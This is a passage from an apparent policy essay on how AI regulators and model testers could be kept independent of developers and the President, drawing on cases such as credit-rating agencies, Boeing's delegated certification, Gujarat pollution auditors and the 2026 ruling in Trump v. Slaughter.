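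The Office of Thrift Supervision depended on fees from the savings institutions it regulated, which could take their fees to another regulator. Washington Mutual supplied between 12 and 15 percent of the office's revenue. Senate investigators found that the office had identified serious problems in the bank's lending for years without forcing it to fix them. The bank failed in 2008, and Congress later abolished the office.

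Developers operating in New York cannot choose a different state regulator, which removes the worst of these incentives. But there are so few of them that the office would notice if one left the state. The Act also lets the department decide how to calculate each company's share, so the companies can bargain over it from the start. A formula in the statute, with no negotiation over goals, would be safer.

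### Published contacts and limits on job moves

Birhane and colleagues look to the tobacco, pharmaceutical and oil industries for ways to prevent capture, including binding rules on contacts between government and industry. The strictest example is tobacco, where guidelines under the World Health Organization's treaty advise governments to meet the industry only when regulation strictly requires it, and to do so openly. That rule makes sense when officials have little to learn from a company, but it would work badly for unreleased AI models.

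Under a milder rule at the Federal Communications Commission, companies may lobby officials about most pending regulations but must file a public summary of the discussion, usually within two business days. The Commission tightened the rule in 2011 because many summaries gave little idea of what people had discussed. A similar log for the federal AI framework could have shown which changes each developer requested, without revealing the classified tests.

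Publishing records of regulators' contacts with outside groups makes it possible to match a company's request to a change in a policy's text. Accusations of capture in AI policy usually lack this evidence. Publishing the records does not make the contacts more balanced, however. The EPA kept records of its early contacts on air pollution rules, and industry still dominated those contacts.

Research on officials who leave for private jobs is mixed. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that US patent examiners granted more patents to law firms that later hired them. But a 2015 study by Ed deHaan and colleagues found that Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers who later joined law firms defending companies had generally been tougher in their enforcement cases. A tough record may have shown prospective employers the lawyers' skill, whereas patent examiners could please a future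 employer by granting patents.

AI testers who hope to work for a developer later could have a reason to be lenient or to show their skill, depending on which the developers look for when hiring. A long ban on working for any developer would remove the incentive to be lenient, but it would also discourage good candidates. Regulators already struggle to hire specialists because companies pay more, as von Knebel notes in a policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila. Narrower limits would deter fewer people. Testers could stay out of decisions about former employers and wait a year before joining a company whose model they had examined, with the government paying their salary during that year.

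### Published test results

An agency that must publish its results cannot quietly ignore a failed test, and customers and legislators can use what it publishes. The effect of publication on safety is uncertain even in simple cases. Los Angeles County began making restaurants display hygiene grades in 1998. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie found in 2003 that hygiene improved and that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about a fifth. In 2019 Daniel Ho and colleagues reanalysed the health data and attributed the apparent fall to a salmonella outbreak in southern California that had raised admissions before the grades appeared.

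Unlike hygiene inspectors, who use one checklist for every restaurant, AI testers change their methods as models change, and publishing full results may show attackers which weaknesses to exploit. A workable rule could require the agency to publish, by a fixed date, which tests it ran, whether the model crossed a stated threshold and whether the developer fixed the problem, while keeping the methods secret. The rule would have to be in a statute because officials can stop voluntary publication, as they did with the American testing centre's reviews in June 2026.

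### Federally funded assessors

In October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists proposed that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres to assess frontier models under Trump's June order. These centres depend on federal money, but contractors run them (Congressional Research Service, *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, 2026). They exist partly because they can hire technical experts whom agencies struggle to recruit. The federation's candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which already have secure facilities and do cybersecurity work for the agencies concerned.

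Under the proposal, a centre would check the government's classified assessment of a model, and federal officials would still make the final decision. Because their agreements restrict outside work, the centres would not rely on money from the developers they assessed. An earlier proposal, the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, would create a new centre of this kind for the Commerce Department, to develop tests and advise on AI security.

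This is a good way to reduce dependence on industry, but it leaves the centres dependent on the government. A sponsoring agency can let an agreement expire, and the Defense Department is a large buyer of AI and an opponent of Anthropic in court. A centre that expected to lose its funding for an unwelcome finding might be no more independent than one funded by a developer. Several years of guaranteed funding and a right to publish at least a summary of findings would help protect the centres' independence.

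The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria, based on the functions an organisation performs, for choosing the "trusted partners" that receive powerful models early. A water company or bank that did not qualify could then see why. It still could not sue, but it could take a specific complaint to a member of Congress.

### Licensed private verifiers

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, would give private assessors a larger role. In their plan for "regulatory markets", the government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and licenses private companies as regulators to achieve them. Each AI developer must hire one of these regulators. The regulators compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government audits them and revokes the licences of those that fail.

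*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes a voluntary scheme in which developers certified by a government-authorised private body would gain protection from some lawsuits over their customers' misuse of models. The House draft of June 2026 would require private assessors to audit the leading developers twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

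Hadfield and Clark's plan addresses a weakness of government agencies, which pay too little and learn too slowly. It also makes the legislature state an outcome, as Lowi would have wanted. However, it works only if the government can measure that outcome. Officials can tell a good private regulator from a bad one by counting car crashes over enough miles, but they cannot do this for a catastrophe that has never happened. A lenient regulator and a strict one would have identical records until a disaster occurred, and developers would have an incentive to hire the lenient one.

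Credit-rating agencies show how this can go wrong. They estimate how likely a borrower is to repay, and from 1975 US regulators gave legal weight to the ratings of approved agencies. Investors paid for the ratings until about 1970, when the agencies began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Moody's switched a few years before Standard & Poor's, so John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie (2012) could compare them. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher on average for the same bonds. After Standard & Poor's switched, its ratings rose to match.

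By the 2000s, banks that sold mortgage securities could choose whichever credit rating agency gave them the best grade. Congress's financial crisis commission reported that 83 percent of the mortgage securities Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 later lost that rating. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found in 2011 that as a third agency, Fitch, gained market share, the two larger agencies issued higher and less informative ratings. This is direct evidence against relying on competition among verifiers when the companies they assess choose them.

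### Boeing's delegated certification

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers' employees certify on its behalf that parts of an aircraft meet safety rules, because it could not hire enough engineers to do all the work itself. Most aircraft certified this way have been very safe. From 2009, Boeing managed its own unit of these employees, who acted for the FAA but depended on Boeing for their pay and promotion. In a 2016 internal survey, 39 percent of respondents said they had experienced or might experience undue pressure.

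The unit did much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Boeing added software that could push the aircraft's nose down and later made it considerably more powerful, but key FAA officials did not learn the extent of the change. The software contributed to crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 that killed 346 people. The case shows that an agency can delegate so much work that it no longer knows what to ask, though it does not prove that delegation caused the error, since FAA engineers might have missed the danger too.

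Congress had expanded this kind of delegation, with the industry's support, in a law that President Trump signed three weeks before the first crash. This was Lowi's fourth step, in which the beneficiaries of an arrangement defend and extend it. After the crashes, Congress partly reversed course with a 2020 law that required the FAA to approve the individual company employees who act on its behalf and prohibited managers from interfering with their work.

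An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a more thorough remedy. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported readings just below the legal limit. For two years, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues changed the rules for a randomly chosen group of factories, assigning auditors at random, paying them a fixed fee from a central fund, and having engineers repeat some of the measurements. Auditors under the new rules were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit, and the factories they audited cut pollution.

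The same method could work for licensed AI verifiers. Developers would pay into a fund, the government would assign verifiers at random, and a second team would repeat a sample of the tests. With only a few developers and a few qualified verifiers, random assignment would protect less than it did in Gujarat, because each verifier would soon have worked with every developer. Pollution auditors also had a set limit to check against. AI verifiers would have one only if the legislature or an agency had first decided which test results were unacceptable.

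### Independence from the president

A federal agency with stable funding, strict rules on contacts and good outside assessors could still have to do what the President wanted. Congress used to limit this risk by giving power to commissions whose members the President could fire only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Interstate Commerce Commission of 1887 was the first modern agency of this kind. In 1935 the Supreme Court upheld such protection for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*.

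President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic members in March 2025 without alleging any such fault, and one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. On 29 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against her six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) and overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that an agency uses executive power when it carries out Congress's instructions against private parties, and that the President must be able to fire the people who use that power. His examples from the FTC were issuing binding rules, deciding cases against companies, and suing them in federal court.

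An AI commission that could set testing rules, punish developers or block a release would probably do at least one of these things, so the President could fire its members at will, whatever the statute said. The ruling also means that the more a federal statute leaves open, the more the President can decide through officials who know they can lose their jobs. Roberts called the FTC's authority over "unfair or deceptive" practices "startlingly abstract" and held that deciding what such phrases mean is executive work.

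The Court left room for bodies that help Congress by investigating and reporting. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, already does this, and the President cannot fire its head. Congress could create a similar office to test AI models and publish the results. It is less clear whether such an office could force a developer to hand over a model. If Congress made a failed test automatically block a release, the office would be applying the law to a company, which the Court would probably consider executive power. Under current law, a federal testing body that can block releases therefore probably cannot also be independent of the President.

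The Federal Reserve is an exception that AI regulators are unlikely to share. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court upheld job protection for the Federal Reserve's governors because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). That tradition goes back to the first national banks. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, describes the decision as narrow, concerning the administration's failure to let the governor argue her case.

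Congress can still constrain a commission through its procedures. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring minimum attendance and supermajority votes for decisions. Suppose an AI commission had five members, no more than three of them from the President's party, and needed four votes to act. The members from the President's party could not act without at least one of the others. But the President could fire the others, leaving the commission with too few members to act.

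The effect of a paralysed commission would depend on whether developers needed its approval before releasing a model. If they did, paralysis would stop new models, and the companies would press the President to fill the seats. If they could release a model unless the commission objected, paralysis would suit any company that wanted to avoid review. Congress could also take powers back from an agency, though Justice Gorsuch warned that doing so might require enough votes to override a veto.

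Protecting regulators from removal by the President does not guarantee their independence from industry. Members of the Civil Aeronautics Board had the same job protection as FTC commissioners, yet they kept new airlines out for forty years. This began to change under a chairman whom President Carter had chosen for his support of competition.

*Slaughter* concerns only the federal government. States can protect their regulators from being fired as far as their own constitutions allow, although New York chose to put its AI office under a superintendent whom the governor appoints. But Congress could override state AI laws, which would leave oversight to federal officials whom the President can fire.
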